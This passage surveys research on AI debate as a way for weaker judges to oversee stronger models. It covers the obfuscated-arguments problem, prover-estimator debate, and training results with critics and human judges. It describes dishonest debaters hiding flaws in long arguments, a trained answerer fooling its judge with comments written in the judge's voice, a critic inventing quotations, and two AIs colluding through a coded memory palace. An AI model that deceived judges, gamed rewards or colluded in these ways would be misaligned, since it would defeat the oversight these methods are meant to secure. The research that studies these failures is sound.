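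The researchers address this with cross-examination. The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved just after it made the claim, and quote the reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate went on to examine, so it can't choose whichever meaning of "between" would help the debater. If it says "between" includes the end points, the two ranges overlap and the total of seven doesn't follow. If it says "between" excludes them, both counts are wrong. Saving a copy is easy with a language model. In debates between people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

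Cross-examination, like a committed answer, makes a player settle what it means before it knows which meaning would help it. This exposes a debater that changes its story, but it doesn't help an opponent who can't tell where the error is.

### An error that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion so that both sides know the argument contains an error but neither can find it.

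A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X. At least one of those statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number.

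Barnes and Christiano don't expect this exact trick to fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments about factors. But they also give a general method. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and otherwise the first is false, so an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can then split each claim in two with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

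If the honest debater has to pick one claim to dispute, it finds the false one in only one debate out of 1,024 and loses the rest. The judge would have to check 973 of the claims to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the error. Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't work either, because a sound argument with 1,024 true claims looks almost the same, with nearly every claim the judge checks being true in both cases.

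"Which of these claims is false?" is the debate form of an unanswerable question, because it has a definite answer that neither player can find. This makes it worse than a trapdoor problem, where the questioner knows the answer. Barnes and Christiano report that they could apparently build arguments with such hidden flaws for every physics question they were studying. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

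The honest debater can still say how likely each claim is to be true, but rewarding only wins discourages this. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. Such claims turn out to be true 98 times in 100, and in those cases the dishonest debater's estimate looks better.

Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. If each debater scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater scores about 0.09 less on average. But with 1,024 claims and one error, a debater that overstates its confidence still scores slightly higher than its opponent in 1,023 of 1,024 debates, so it would rarely lose during training.

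### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which debater has to find the error. The prover breaks its argument into sub-claims, and the estimator only says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

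A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and the prover earns a small payment if it matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into sub-claims.
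3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false sub-claims. A random draw from these combinations determines whether the claim counts as true (1) or false (0).
4. If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.
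5. The prover chooses a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the random draw.

For example, if the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and the judge finds the claim true in the last round, a prover earns 0.4 for having said "too low" and loses 0.4 for having said "too high".

The prover reaches the argument with 1,024 claims by splitting in two ten times. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0, so the prover earns nothing for its opening answer. The estimator then says that exactly one of the two sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. As the prover keeps splitting, the estimator's probability for the current claim rises from 1/2 to 3/4, then 7/8, and finally 1,023/1,024. If the prover says "too low" before the judge checks the last claim, it gains 1/1,024 in 1,023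 debates out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other one. Its average gain is zero, although the same argument would have won almost every ordinary debate.

An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires assuming that the prover knows the right answer to every sub-claim and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a constant that the designers choose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument depends on all q of its steps, ρ is q, because any single error ruins it.

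The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round. An estimator could lie consistently for several rounds while an honest prover loses points, so the payment in the round that exposes the lie has to be large enough to make up for those losses. As a result, the opening payment, which rewards the right answer, is much smaller than later ones. With ten levels of sub-claims, it is 1/2,048 of the stake in the last round if ρ is 2, and about a seventh if ρ is 1.2.

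A low ρ therefore gives training a clearer signal, but an honest prover can then lose with a true argument that depends on every step, as mathematical proofs often do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these errors because the protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability. They suggest debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean instead.

The theory is also limited by the bound on the estimator's computation, which includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion, so each round can split an argument into only a few sub-claims. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in how the original main theorem defined stability. The guarantee also describes an equilibrium in which the estimator responds nearly as well as it can to the prover's strategy, and training may not reach that equilibrium.

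### Training prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in this game. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages and two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator. Larger models stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. They trained the estimator in every iteration, on the Brier score of its probabilities, and the prover in every fifth.

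Neither player clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator's guesses stayed near 0.5, the safe guess under the Brier score, even though it had access to the passage. The prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better, and 120 iterations took four days.

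Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn, not just to scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and it can have had only about 20 updates in 100 iterations, so the experiment mostly shows that learning never got started. They also list small models, shallow debates and the lack of any test with deliberately hidden flaws among their limitations, and they don't think the result refutes the theory.

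### Debates with a critic

Debate training has been more successful with simpler debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first debate training to make judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had shown no significant gain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

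The answerer wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic in the questioner's role, argued against it. The judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The answerer earned r, the share of votes that it was correct, and the critic earned 1 − r. This is the plain rule of rewarding the questioner for every wrong answer, except that a judge decides what counts as wrong.

The answerer's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 per cent when the judge worked without a critic, 74.7 per cent with a critic, and 77.3 per cent when the answerer trained on the true answers. The critic mattered more later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one because the answerer learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments in the judge's voice.

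The critic did find real faults, such as skipped steps and unjustified claims. But it also learned habits that its reward encouraged. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It quibbled about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the answerer's solution. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50–150 words. With the weakened judge, letting the answerer reply to the critique also helped.

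In a separate experiment, the critic trained with the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A questioner can therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to expose the error.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps without any training. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on coding problems and logic puzzles. In three of the five pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance.

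The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory that successive replies narrow the dispute, although further rounds might still matter in training.

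Debate also helped human judges in a study of 507 participants by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither trained for debate, debated claims about little-known topics in science and technology. Judges chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Weighted voting among several judges gave the highest accuracy, which rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

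Even that is far below the 90 per cent that Barnes and her colleagues had aimed for, and guessing would score 50. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, although the fall could be due to chance.

### Drawing the question at random

Many of these tricks depend on debaters choosing what to question. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 proposal, *True understanding comes from passing exams*, removes that choice. An AI that knows something has to make a person understand it. The person then takes an exam with a single question, drawn at random from a list too long to memorise. The question may be too technical for the person, so a second AI explains it in plain language. Both AIs earn a reward if the person answers correctly.

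Several rules block shortcuts. The second AI never sees the new evidence behind the answers and never interacts with the person, so it can't pass on the answer. Given what the second AI knows, each question is about equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no". The list also includes the opposite of every question, so always answering "no" is right only half the time. The exam is occasional and unannounced, so the first AI has to teach properly every time.

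Nobody gains from a wrong answer here, so neither AI has a reason to favour secrets or ambiguous questions. But nobody looks for weak points either. If the person has misunderstood something that affects one question in 1,024, a random question has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing it, the same odds that the honest debater faced with the obfuscated argument. Random questions are a fair test of overall understanding, but finding a rare gap takes a questioner who knows where to look.

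Both AIs share the goal of helping the person succeed, so they could also cooperate to cheat. One commenter suggested that the first AI could have the person memorise a short coded message as objects in an imagined building, known as a memory palace. The second AI could then turn a question about proteins into "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm color?", which the person would answer correctly without understanding proteins.

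Armstrong agreed that this could work if the person was able and willing to do it. But he called the trick brittle because both AIs would need to know the exact sequence of objects, and he thought making them less certain about each other might break it. He didn't know whether memorised data would do better than something like real understanding on a list of more than a billion questions. Another commenter doubted that such a list could exist, because it was hard to think of questions that a machine could generate in huge numbers but that people could understand only after translation.
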